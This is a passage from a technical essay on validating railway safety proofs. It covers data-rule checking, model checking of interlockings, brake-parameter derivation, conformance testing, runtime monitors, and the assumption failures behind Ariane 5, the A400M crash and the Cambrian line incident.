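CLEARSY's Data Solver deals with part of this problem by giving a third verdict, "none", when the data contains nothing that a rule applies to. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) applied 42 rules to a test station with planted errors. Seven rules failed, each because of a planted error, 28 passed, and the other seven returned "none". A rule about maximum loop length, for instance, tests nothing in a station without loops. If an engineer knows that the station has loops, "none" reveals a mistake in the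 rule or the data that a "pass" would have hidden.

The missing rules are harder to notice than the faulty ones. Lecomte and Germain collected 147 rules from four specifications of the European Train Control System and found that a model of the track layout was enough to check only 43 of them. Of the others, 45 concern the content of the messages that trackside transmitters send to trains, 30 depend on the behaviour of the equipment on board, 19 on operating procedures and 10 on how the messages are encoded. A station that passes all 43 has therefore been checked against fewer than a third of the rules, and the rest have to be checked in other ways. When they wrote, Lecomte and Germain had translated 22 of the 43 for the solver.

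Lecomte and Germain used the language model Claude to draft the rules. Some drafts looked plausible but were wrong, including rules on the distance between transmitters. The solver rejects a draft that breaks its syntax or mixes up types of data, but it cannot detect a well-formed rule that requires too little. CLEARSY therefore has an engineer other than the author review each rule, as it already did for rules written by people. Lecomte and Germain have not yet published how many drafts the reviewers rejected.

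### Present practice

According to ter Beek and colleagues, checking configuration data with B has become standard in railway projects worldwide, including metros, main lines and high-speed lines. Lecomte and Germain note that it is still recent on main lines with the European Train Control System. Alstom has used DTVT for metros in Mexico City, Toronto, São Paulo and Panama. In an early account, Lecomte and colleagues report that DTVT checked up to 50,000 spreadsheet cells against up to 200 rules in about ten minutes. CLEARSY, the vendor, states in *Safe validation of railway track topology* (2026) that Siemens has used the Data Solver for several years.

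Writing and testing the rules takes most of the time, but as with the general proof, this work is done only once. Alstom's first projects produced a set of rules that all its projects share, and later projects added rules of their own. When a table changes, the computer repeats the whole check automatically. This matters on a line under construction, where the data go through many versions. Siemens had run ProB on seven versions of the data for Paris line 1 by the time of the results above.

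### Verifying each station as a whole

Engineers can do without the general proof if they build a complete model of one station's control system, including its configuration data, and use a model checker to search for a collision or derailment. They mostly do this for interlockings.

Ter Beek and colleagues describe how suppliers have automated the work. A railway engineer enters the track layout and the interlocking table, which lists the train routes and the conditions for setting each one. Software then generates the model and the safety properties, and the model checker checks whether the model satisfies them.

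Searching the complete model tests the station's behaviour directly, so it can find faults in both the data and the generic software. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes how engineers in Belgium prepared each station's data by hand and could leave out one of the conditions for clearing a signal. A data check finds this omission only if one of its rules requires the missing condition, but a search of the model can find it without such a rule, because the signal turns green when it should not and two trains can meet.

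The method can also show that a station is safe when it fails a data check only because the general proof assumes more than that station needs. In a case like the one in São Paulo, where an assertion was false but the problem was not critical, a complete model could show whether the deviation matters.

Model checking is limited mainly by the number of states. A station with 30 sets of points and 50 signals, each with two positions, has 2⁸⁰ combinations, about 10²⁴, even with no trains in the model. Each additional signal doubles the number. In early studies, model checkers could handle only small railway networks. The work of checking a table grows far more slowly. Doubling the entries doubles the number of comparisons for a simple rule and roughly quadruples it for a rule about pairs of entries.

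Researchers reduce the search by leaving out the parts of the station that cannot affect the property being checked, or by dividing the network and verifying each part separately. Some tools combine a search of short runs with induction. They check that the property holds for the first k steps, then prove that after any k safe steps the next one is also safe. This covers runs of any length without visiting every state, as an invariant does in a general proof.

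RATP first used such methods in 2009 to verify the interlockings of metro line 3bis, in parallel with conventional testing, and later used them for lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Alstom has verified interlockings for metro lines in Amsterdam, Lusail and Guadalajara. Station size is no longer the obstacle it was in the 1990s, but each new station, and each change to an existing one, needs a new verification.

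The general proof is worth the effort when many sites share the same software, because each software version then needs only one validation, as Badeau and Doche-Petit note. For a handful of stations, or for software that nobody has proved in general form, verifying each complete model is likely to take less work. An operator can also use both methods, as RATP did on line 1, with OVADO for the trackside data and a model checker for the interlockings.

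### Correct by every rule and still wrong

Both methods start from the tables and take them as a description of the track. A table can be complete, consistent and wrong.

The published example from Siemens contains a second table, which assigns the numbered elements to stretches of track. It has entries for elements 1 to 36 except number 20, which therefore receives the default value 0. The assertion for this table allows 0 as "undetermined", so it is true whether the section has no element 20 or someone forgot to enter it.

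Some errors contradict other entries in the tables. If the tables also list the height of the track at each signal, a rule can check each slope against the difference in height between signals, and a mistyped slope will fail the check. The rule does not help if both figures come from the same faulty drawing.

Suppose a descent has a gradient of 6% but the table gives it as 3%. The entry is within the ±5% limits that the braking proof assumes, so the assertion is true. ProB's two routines, a second tool chain and a proved checker all evaluate it as true because they all read the figure 3. To find the error, someone has to compare the tables with the line itself.

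## Checking the data and the model against the physical site

Surveyors can find such an error by measuring heights along the track. If the table lists a 3% slope but the track descends at 6%, it drops 30 m over 500 m instead of 15 m, so even a rough measurement reveals the mistake. Errors close to the limit are harder to find. Braking power is even harder to check, because it varies from one stop to the next.

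### Surveying the track

The slope between two points is the difference in height divided by the distance. If each height can be wrong by 10 mm, the difference can be wrong by 20 mm. Over 100 m this is an error of 0.02 percentage points, but over 10 m it is 0.2, so a slope measured at 4.9% could exceed the 5% limit.

Placing the points further apart reduces this error but hides short steep stretches. A 100 m stretch with an average descent of 4.9% can consist of 50 m at 4% and 50 m at 5.8%. To find the steeper half, surveyors need closely spaced points and heights accurate enough for that spacing. Each height has to be accurate to within 1 mm to keep the gradient error over 10 m within 0.02 percentage points.

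Positions need to be checked as carefully as slopes. If the table places a stopping point 10 m beyond its true position, even a correct controller can let a train run 10 m too far.

The form of the data can add a further error. According to *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a guide from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), trackside equipment sends each train the slopes ahead as a series of constant values, one for each stretch of track. Real slopes change gradually, so a value is safe only if it is at least as unfavourable as the real slope everywhere on its stretch.

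### From brake tests to a guaranteed deceleration

To measure braking, engineers run a train at a known speed v on level track, apply the emergency brakes and measure the stopping distance d. The average deceleration is v²/(2d). A train that stops from 20 m/s in 182 m has braked at about 1.1 m/s². Because the speed is squared, a 2% error in speed changes the result by about 4%.

The proof needs a deceleration that the brakes deliver at every stop, including stops with worn pads, a failed brake unit or wet rails. The European Train Control System (ETCS) derives this value from the nominal deceleration with two correction factors:

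guaranteed deceleration = nominal deceleration × K_dry × [K_wet + a(1 − K_wet)]

The nominal deceleration applies under fixed reference conditions, with all brakes working. ERA explains that ETCS prescribes these conditions because some countries tended to include hidden margins in their nominal values.

K_dry corrects for variation in deceleration between stops on dry rails. Engineers can calculate it by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for the condition of the pads, cylinders and other parts and works out the resulting deceleration. They then choose K_dry so that the brakes fall short of the corrected deceleration only with a stated small probability.

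K_wet accounts for the loss of braking on slippery rails. It comes from field tests of the wheel slide protection, which keeps braked wheels from locking. The weight a ranges from 0, where the full loss counts, to 1, where none of it does.

The train operator is responsible for both correction factors. The infrastructure manager, which runs the track, chooses the permitted probability and the weight a.

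Suppose a train has a nominal deceleration of 1.3 m/s², K_dry is 0.8 and K_wet is 0.9. With a = 0, the guaranteed deceleration is 0.94 m/s², too low for a proof that assumes 1.0. With a = 1, it is 1.04 m/s², which is enough only if the rails never become as slippery as in the tests. Whether the proof covers this train therefore depends on a judgement about the rails, although b looks like a property of the train.

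ERA's example is a high-speed train at 300 km/h on a 1% descent. K_dry is between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the speed, K_wet is 0.893 and a is 0, so the computer assumes only 71% to 74% of the nominal deceleration. It first signals the driver to brake 7,513 m before the stopping point. This distance includes the 1,083 m the train covers in the 13 seconds allowed for the driver's reactions.

The permitted probability in this example is one in a billion. Engineers cannot confirm a probability this small with braking tests, so it rests on the simulation and its assumptions. If the simulation treats the brake units as independent, for instance, it will not account for a faulty batch of pads fitted to the whole train. UIC's *Braking Questions* (2008), from the international union of railways, compares calculated margins with data from recorders on trains in several countries, including Germany,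 Austria, Italy and France. Europe has had a standard for deriving the brake parameters, EN 17997, since 2025. According to the summary in iTeh's *Railway applications* (2025), the standard's subjects include verification of the calculation tools and documentation of the input data.

### What it means for a model to conform

Correct numbers are not enough if the equations are wrong, for example because they leave out the time the brakes take to build up.

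Conformance means that the model allows everything the real system does. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset conformance testing of hybrid automata*, introduced a form of it for safety properties, called reachset conformance. It compares reachable sets. The reachable set of a model at time k contains every output, such as a position or speed, that the model can produce at that time from a given start and a given sequence of commands, whatever values the uncertain quantities take within their bounds. The start and the commands together make up a test case m. The model conforms if:

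for every time k and every test case m: Yₖ(real system, m) ⊆ Yₖ(model, m)

Here Yₖ is the reachable set and ⊆ means "is contained in". If the model's set never includes a position beyond the stopping point, the real train cannot pass that point either. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that the relation is both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. It is necessary because, if the real system could produce an output that the model cannot, a proof that the model never produces that output would not hold for the real system.

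Reachset conformance is enough to transfer properties that concern one moment at a time, such as "the train never passes its stopping point". Properties that relate different moments, such as "once the speed starts to fall, it never rises again", need trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce each run as a whole. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum that a disturbance moves to the left or to the right, where it remains one step later. The reachable set contains both positions at both times, so the sets alone would also permit a jump from one side to the other. On a simulated pendulum, models fitted only for reachset conformance enclosed 99% of new runs in their reachable sets but reproduced none of them as a whole.

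### Widening the bounds until the measurements fit

A model that predicts a single outcome almost never conforms, because real measurements scatter around the prediction. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a remedy in three steps:

1. Engineers build an ordinary model, from physics or from data.
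2. They add uncertain terms where the model may be wrong, for example in the response of the brakes or in the sensor readings.
3. They calculate bounds on these terms that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while enclosing every measurement from the tests.

The calculation is easiest when engineers can measure the complete state and model the uncertainty as a term added to the prediction. In this case, described in *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), they subtract each predicted state from the measured one and then find the smallest box that contains all the differences.

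Suppose a model predicts that a train braking from 20 m/s will slow to 19.0 m/s after one second, and three tests give 18.95, 19.05 and 19.10 m/s. The measured speeds differ from the prediction by −0.05 to 0.10 m/s. In the worst test, the train's average deceleration was 0.1 m/s² less than predicted, so the braking proof that allows for a disturbance of up to u covers these tests only if u is at least 0.1 m/s².

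Lützow and colleagues tried the procedure on a car brake on a test bench. In each of eight tests, they braked from the equivalent of 100 km/h with a commanded pressure of 54 bar and recorded the pressure and the braking torque for 1.5 seconds. The tests differed in temperature and in whether the disk was dry, wet or corroded.

No single prediction fitted all these conditions. A model fitted jointly to six of the tests had a mean squared error in the pressure of 0.175, compared with 0.010 to 0.023 for models fitted to one test each. Even a coarse division of the conditions gives 96 combinations, so fitting a separate model to each would have taken a lot of work. Lützow and colleagues instead kept the joint model and calculated bounds from the same six tests. The resulting reachable sets also enclosed every measurement from the other two tests.

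This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the two remaining tests combined conditions that had each already occurred among the six. All eight tests used the same disk, pads and commanded pressure, so they provide no evidence about gentler braking or another car's brakes.

Lützow and colleagues then doubled the gain of the pressure controller, which determines how strongly it reacts to an error, and ran a ninth test. The pressure built up faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the old reachable sets no longer covered all of it. The update widened the bound on the pressure response from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque from 0.27 to 0.73. The new sets enclose the ninth test by construction, so this test cannot also be evidence that they are wide enough.

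### What a finite number of tests can show

Tests can refute conformance but cannot prove it, because the next run may fall outside the bounds. They can, however, limit how often this is likely to happen. If a fraction p of all runs would violate the bounds, the probability that n independent tests include none of these runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the violation rate is p = 1%, the probability of seeing no violations in n = 300 tests is about 4.9%. If 300 tests produce no violations, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. A single violation would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

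The calculation assumes that the engineers fixed the bounds before the tests. If they fit the bounds to the tests, a clean result is no surprise, and they need more data for the same confidence. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff show that, with d bounds fitted to n tests, the model will on average cover at least this share of new tests:

1 − d/(n + 1)

For the brake bench, with six bounds and six tests, this gives 1/7, or about 14%. Even this is generous, because the same six tests were also used to fit the underlying model. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would take many more tests. By a related formula in the paper on uncertainty sets, engineers who fit six bounds need about 1,050 tests to be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%, compared with 300 if they fix the bounds beforehand.

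The guarantee becomes useful with more data. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff fitted seven bounds to 200 test cases recorded on a KUKA industrial robot. The formula guarantees average coverage of 96.5%, and the models covered about 98% of new test cases.

These figures hold only if the tests are independent and resemble later operation. Three hundred stops by one train on one dry day are closer to a single test repeated 300 times, and provide little evidence about other trains or wet rails. Engineers often deliberately test in severe conditions, which can reveal more than random testing, but the 1% then applies to the mix of conditions they chose.

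*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) bases its bounds for a car-like robot, one-tenth the size of a real car, on three runs, because bounds from a single run were too narrow for the others. On a new run, the reachable sets contained 96.4%, 98.2% and 98.2% of the measurements, for targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. The paper counts all three targets as met, although the last result is slightly below 99%. One or two measurements could account for that difference, so one new run is not enough to tell whether the bounds reach the 99% target.

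By the same arithmetic, engineers would need about three billion stops without a violation to be 95% confident from tests alone that the violation rate is below one in a billion, so ETCS relies on simulation.

### How wide to make the bounds

Wider bounds cover more of what the real system does, but they make the controller more conservative. A train moving at 20 m/s with brakes of 1.0 m/s² must allow 222 m to stop if the disturbance bound is 0.1 m/s², 286 m if it is 0.3, and 400 m if it is 0.5. At 1.0 the proof no longer applies, because it requires the braking deceleration b to be greater than the disturbance bound u.

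Longer braking distances require larger gaps between trains, so fewer trains can run per hour. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) commissioned an evaluation of several braking algorithms for US passenger trains, using simulation and a limited number of field tests, and noted that such algorithms had proved overly conservative. In Europe, ERA (2024) described changes that make the ETCS braking curves better reflect real train behaviour.

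Better information about the system allows narrower bounds without reducing coverage. ETCS has a second method for trains whose composition changes, such as freight trains. The driver or the person preparing the train enters a single percentage for its braking power, and a general formula converts it into a deceleration. ERA applies both methods to the same three-coach train at 160 km/h. With data specific to the train, the driver is told to brake 2,107 m before the stopping point. With the percentage, the distance is 357 m longer, at 2,464 m.

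Lützow and colleagues prove that conformance is preserved when engineers connect conforming models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. One team can therefore test the hydraulic unit while another tests the friction between pad and disk, before a complete brake exists. However, the combined model is usually more conservative than one fitted to the whole brake, because it allows the worst cases of both parts to coincide even if they never do.

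Because the bounds must enclose every measurement, a single outlier can determine them. If a faulty sensor produced the outlier, keeping it makes the controller needlessly cautious. But if the outlier was real and the engineers discard it, the bounds no longer cover something the system has already done. It is safest to discard a measurement only after finding the fault that caused it, however implausible the value looks.

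Engineers can also use different bounds for different conditions. ERA (2022) lists three maximum decelerations for reduced adhesion among the values a railway can set. Trains can then brake later on good rails, but someone has to recognise when the rails are slippery.

### When to repeat the checks

A survey or a brake test describes the installation on the day of the measurement. Several kinds of change can make it out of date:

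| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Wear of pads and wheels | Braking power | Brake tests at fixed intervals |
| New brake parts or another type of pad | Braking power and response time | Brake tests and the calculation of the correction factors, before the train returns to service |
| New controller software | How the equipment responds to commands | Conformance tests, even if no mechanical part has changed |
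| Rebuilt or subsiding track | Slopes and positions | The survey of that stretch, then the validation of the data |
| Weather outside the tested range | Adhesion | Tests in the new conditions, with a lower assumed deceleration until then |

When wear is gradual, the time between tests depends on the margin between the measured value and the value the proof assumes. Suppose a test finds that a train's guaranteed deceleration is 1.08 m/s², the proof assumes 1.00 m/s², and wear reduces the deceleration by at most 0.01 m/s² a month. The margin lasts at least eight months. If the test can be wrong by 0.02 m/s², the next test is due after six months.

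Recorders on trains in service can take measurements between these tests, but an ordinary gentle stop does not show how strongly the emergency brakes would have slowed the train.

How to update the bounds depends on what has changed. If the system is the same and engineers have more tests, Lützow and colleagues keep the old bounds and widen them where necessary. If the system has changed and engineers have tested it again, they let the old bounds shrink by a chosen factor. After doubling the gain, they allowed a reduction of only 1%, because one new test was weak evidence compared with six old ones. If no one has tested the changed system yet, engineers can widen the bounds by judgement, but they have no statistical guarantee until they measure again.

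A computer can also update the bounds during operation. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) applies such a method to a small robot car, in one experiment with a 2 kg load on top. But a proof for the old bounds does not cover wider ones, so each update must be checked against the bounds the proof assumes.

If the new values violate the assumptions, the general proof may still be usable. For example, if a train's guaranteed deceleration falls to 0.95 m/s², the railway can enter the new value for b. But if the brakes now take two seconds to respond and the model assumes that they act at once, no value of b makes up for the delay at every speed, so engineers have to add the delay to the model and check whether the proof still holds.

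## Accidents and faults traced to unchecked assumptions

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, a test flight of the Airbus A400M transport aircraft and a morning's train service in Wales each went wrong because of a false assumption that nobody had checked. The engineers relied on ordinary analysis, tests and procedures rather than formal proofs. Investigators studied these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases show how assumptions fail but not how often. A 2017 study of three verified systems found that software with a formal proof can fail in similar ways.

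### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traces the loss to a number too large for the space the programmers had reserved for it.

Two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's attitude and movement. Their software converted a value called the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The developers assumed the bias would stay below this limit.

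The assumption was true for Ariane 4, the rocket the engineers had written the software for. They had analysed the conversions and found seven variables that might overflow. To keep the load on the unit's computer within 80%, they protected only four. They judged that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Ariane 4 never had this failure, because on its trajectory the bias could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight.

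The horizontal bias depends on the horizontal velocity, which builds up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. If the bias grows in proportion to the velocity, any margin below a factor of five on Ariane 4 disappears on Ariane 5. About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the bias passed the limit in both units. Each unit's computer reported an error and shut down, as the specification required. The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

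By then, the calculation that failed no longer served any purpose, because it aligns the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it continued into the flight so that the launch team could resume a countdown stopped in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the developers kept it so that both rockets could share the software. Lions presumes that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

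The shutdown rule depended on another assumption, that errors come from random hardware faults. Two identical units rarely suffer the same random fault at once, so it makes sense to switch off the faulty one and use the other. But a design error is present in both units, and the standby unit shut down about 0.05 seconds before the active one because of the same error.

Comparing the largest bias expected on the Ariane 5 trajectory with 32,767 would have exposed the fault, but the unit's specification included neither the trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out, nor the software's operating limits. The source code contained no explanation for leaving three variables unprotected, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to notice the assumption.

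A realistic test would also have revealed the fault. Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for the predicted flight. They simulated the complete flight many times, but with software models in place of the real units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they regarded the units as already fully qualified. Lions accepts their technical arguments for leaving the units out, such as the limited precision of the test signals, but sees a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation for Ariane 5. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

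The board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values equipment supplies, and check each one against the equipment's restrictions on use. It also asked for the specifications and test requirements to include trajectory data.

### The A400M at Seville

An A400M crashed near Seville on 9 May 2015, minutes into a pre-delivery test flight, killing four of the six people on board. According to an Airbus statement on the investigators' early findings, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbus confirms engine failure on military plane crash in Spain* (2015), three of the four engines stopped responding normally to the power levers after lift-off. When the crew moved the levers to "flight idle", these engines dropped to that power setting and stayed there despite the crew's attempts to regain power.

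Each A400M engine's computer needs calibration data specific to that engine, and the aircraft's safety depended on the assumption that the data were present at take-off. The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the investigation centred on whether someone had accidentally wiped the data on three engines while installing software at an Airbus site. The Reuters report *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) repeats this account. Because the account comes from journalists' sources, it deserves less confidence than the published findings on Ariane 5.

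Installing software is not supposed to remove the data, so it was natural to assume they were in place. An aircraft with four engines can usually survive the loss of one, but the same installation procedure can affect several engines at once, just as the same design error affected both of Ariane's units. There was a specific reason to check from late 2014, when Airbus and European safety authorities received a warning about a similar weakness in the software, according to the Spanish investigators cited by Hepher.

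Reading the data back from each engine's computer after the installation and comparing them with that engine's records would have shown that data were missing. The files would have passed a check before the installation. Validation therefore has to follow the last step that can change the data, even if that step is routine.

Ten days after the crash, Airbus told operators to check the control unit of every engine before the next flight. It also introduced more detailed checks for later work on the engines or their control units, according to Australian Aviation's *Investigators say engines stuck in ‘flight idle’ on crashed A400M* (2015).

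The aircraft had a warning for missing data, but it may have come too late for the pilots to abandon the take-off. *Missing calibration parameters on 3 engines, detected after getting airborne*, a forum post that quotes Reuters, reports that the pilots were first warned at a height of 400 feet (120 m). The same warning before engine start would have kept the aircraft on the ground.

DW's *Did computer bug cause A400M crash?* (2015) quotes Airbus as saying that the aircraft had no structural fault but that final assembly had a serious quality problem. A proof of the engine software in its general form would not have prevented such an accident, because the fault arose while workers were preparing one particular aircraft.

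### Speed restrictions on the Cambrian Coast line

On this line in north-west Wales, the European Train Control System replaces lineside signals. The Radio Block Centre (Platzer and Quesel's "Radio Block Controller") sends each train its movement authority, including any temporary speed limits, which the driver reads from a screen in the cab. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary limits, all on the approach to level crossings, to give people crossing enough warning of a train.

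*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how a signalling controller lost temporary speed limits. The controller restarted itself at about 23:10 on 19 October, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. It kept permanent track data through a restart but lost temporary limits, which a separate server then had to send again. That night the server failed to send them. The next morning four trains ran without the limits, and one passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. If a 30 km/h limit gives someone at a crossing 20 seconds of warning, a train at 80 km/h gives them 7.5 seconds. No accident occurred, and only the fourth driver reported the fault.

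European requirements put the management of speed limits at the highest of four safety integrity levels, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed the server only for level 2. To compensate, its designers relied on signallers to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list after every restart, before letting trains run. The designers assumed that a fault in sending the limits would not affect the display, so the signallers would notice anything missing.

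Suppose the server fails to send the limits after one restart in 1,000, and the signallers miss one such failure in 100. If the two failures are independent, trains run without limits after one restart in 100,000. If every fault that stops the limits also makes the screen show them as present, the signallers catch none of these faults, and trains run without limits after one restart in 1,000.

On the Cambrian line, the Operation thread in the server's program both sent the limits to the controller and processed the controller's replies for the display. When the thread stopped, the screen kept showing the data from before the restart, with green flags marking all seven limits as active, and the button for resuming service became available. The signallers had no sign that anything was wrong. The server had alarms for its links to the controller and to the screen, but both links kept working,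 and no alarm covered the thread.

The designers had some reason to trust the display, because it was required to constantly show the data stored in the controller. However, there was no requirement for these data to take a separate path from the data going the other way. RAIB thinks the programmers in Spain probably did not know that the design depended on this separation.

The software came from a Spanish high-speed line. Ansaldo adapted it for a French line and for the Cambrian line. Much of the Cambrian safety case relied on documents prepared for the French project, which was still unfinished. The French controller was later changed to keep temporary speed limits through a restart. This spared track maintenance staff from verifying the limits after each restart, and it also happened to remove the hazard. Ansaldo did not make the same change on the Cambrian line because it considered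 the signallers' check sufficient.

The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, asked for evidence that someone had fully assessed the French version. It received a review by the French railway SNCF, written before the change, and closed the question. The safety argument passed from one installation to another without a clear list of the conditions it depended on. European standards provide for a generic product safety case, which lists the conditions under which a reusable product meets its safety target. The server had no such safety case, and RAIB believes that rigorous work on one would probably have exposed the fault.

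Analysing the effects of each thread failing would have revealed the problem, as would a test that stopped the Operation thread and compared the screen with the controller's memory. The supplier's engineers ran this test on a replica after the incident and reproduced the failure. The original validation test of the display included no such check. RAIB concluded that a corrupted database probably caused the thread to stop, but could not confirm this because staff had deleted the database and overwritten logs while restoring the service.

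At first, staff entered the limits by hand after each restart and sent a test train along the line. Later they began to confirm the upload with a separate data logger and to check daily that trains were receiving the limits. RAIB also asked for a technical solution that would make these procedures unnecessary. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from the rail regulator, lists this recommendation as closed.

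### Bugs around verified code

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a server crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had written machine-checked proofs that the server code was correct.

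Researchers read the code, specifications and documentation of three verified systems, looking for assumptions that might be false. They then tested the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced operating-system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. The developers confirmed the problems they reported but did not consider one of them a bug.

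The study found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the verified program and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi's developers assumed that one read operation returns a client's whole request. A partial request crashed the server. |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute a repeated request only once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the theorem prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified. |

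Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang, and others corrupted results. Chapar's proof, for instance, was sound but assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once, while its interface used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote a newer value.

To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer recognised repeated requests, and the verifier still accepted it. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that an application could filter out repeated requests itself, and they added a comment to the source code to make this clear. For someone installing the system, the comment matters more than the disagreement because it documents a condition that the application now has to meet.

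Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They also sampled 555 bugs from one year of reports for four widely used unverified systems, and 12 were protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the result suggests that the proofs prevented the errors they were meant to prevent.

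The concentration of bugs at the interfaces is less conclusive. The study excluded faults in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so it cannot show that these are free of bugs. It also covered only three systems and 16 bugs, so the proportions could differ in other systems.

Verified code can fail when it runs out of a resource that its proof does not cover. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use, much as the Event-B railway interlocking had no limit on response times.

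Fonseca and colleagues used their tests to build tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of these tools run the interface code without the verified program and check the properties that the proof assumes, such as messages arriving intact. This is much less work than testing the whole system, because the interface code usually has only a few hundred lines. Another tool deliberately damages the program to check whether the verifier detects the damage, much as engineers test their validation rules with track data they know to be wrong.

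In an earlier study, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof. A more recent post by the testing company Antithesis, *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, concerns programs that implement Raft, the protocol used in Verdi. Only the protocol has a formal specification, and nobody had verified the programs, but the post describes a similar gap, since the code is only as reliable as the assumptions its programmers make when they turn the specification into a product.

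### The four cases compared

| Case | Assumption | Why it seemed reasonable | How it failed | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | The horizontal bias fits into 16 bits | It did on every Ariane 4 flight | Horizontal velocity built up five times as fast | Run the real unit with the Ariane 5 trajectory |
| A400M, 2015 | Every engine's computer holds its calibration data | Installing software should not remove them | The installation reportedly erased the data for three engines | Read the data back after installation and before flight |
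| Cambrian line, 2017 | The display reveals a failed upload | The requirements said it must show the controller's data | One thread served both the upload and the display | Stop the thread in a test and compare the display with the controller |
| Verified distributed systems, 2017 | Interfaces, specifications and tools are correct | They are small or familiar compared with the protocols | Messages arrived incomplete or twice, a specification had a gap, and a tool accepted unverified programs | Test the interfaces under faults, and give the verifier programs it should reject |

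## Monitoring the assumptions during operation and falling back

A monitor protects a system only if it raises the alarm while a safe action is still available. The A400M's warning about missing calibration data reportedly came only after take-off. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer demonstrate on their water tank, uses the safety proof to derive monitors that raise the alarm in time.

### Assumptions that nobody can check before service

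Engineers cannot verify some assumptions by inspecting an installation. The GPS program that Sokolsky and colleagues studied can receive its points straight from a sensor, from software that cleans up the readings, or from a recorded file. Its contract assumes that latitudes lie between −90 and 90 degrees, longitudes lie between −180 and 180, and times never decrease. An operator can connect a different sensor years after the developers have finished, so only a check on the incoming data can show whether these assumptions still hold.

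Sokolsky and colleagues' monitor runs inside the program, which reads its input through a library that the developers cannot change. The monitor therefore receives the numbers that the library returns, not the original text, so the library's conversion could cause an alarm even when the input is valid. To rule this out, they describe the assumption and the monitor as two state machines. They add the library's effects, such as skipping line breaks, to the monitor's machine and check that the resulting machine accepts every input the assumption allows. If the check succeeds, every alarm corresponds to a real violation of the assumption.

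Some invalid input raises no alarm, such as points without line breaks in the version that reads whole lines. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest ending the stream with the number of points, so the monitor can detect when some are missing.

For safety, catching every violation matters more than avoiding false alarms, since a false alarm usually causes delay but a missed violation can kill people. If ModelPlex's monitors raise no alarm, the safety proof covers the current run, but they may raise alarms about harmless deviations.

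### Why an alarm on the safety property comes too late

Suppose the water tank can hold m = 10 litres and now contains x = 9 litres. The controller decides every ε = 2 seconds, and the pipes can fill or drain the tank at up to 1 litre per second.

The simplest monitor would raise an alarm when the level exceeds 10 litres, but by then the tank has overflowed. At an inflow of 1 l/s, a litre would spill before the next reading.

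Monitoring the invariant instead of the guarantee doesn't help with the tank, because both require the level to stay between 0 and 10 litres. The train's invariant, v² ≤ 2b·D, fails before its guarantee does, but still too late. At 20 m/s, with brakes that give 1 m/s², it fails when less than 200 m remain. If the monitor's first alarm comes at 195 m, the train overshoots by 5 m even when it brakes at once. Mitsch and Platzer give the general reason: the controller is proved safe only from states in which the invariant is true.

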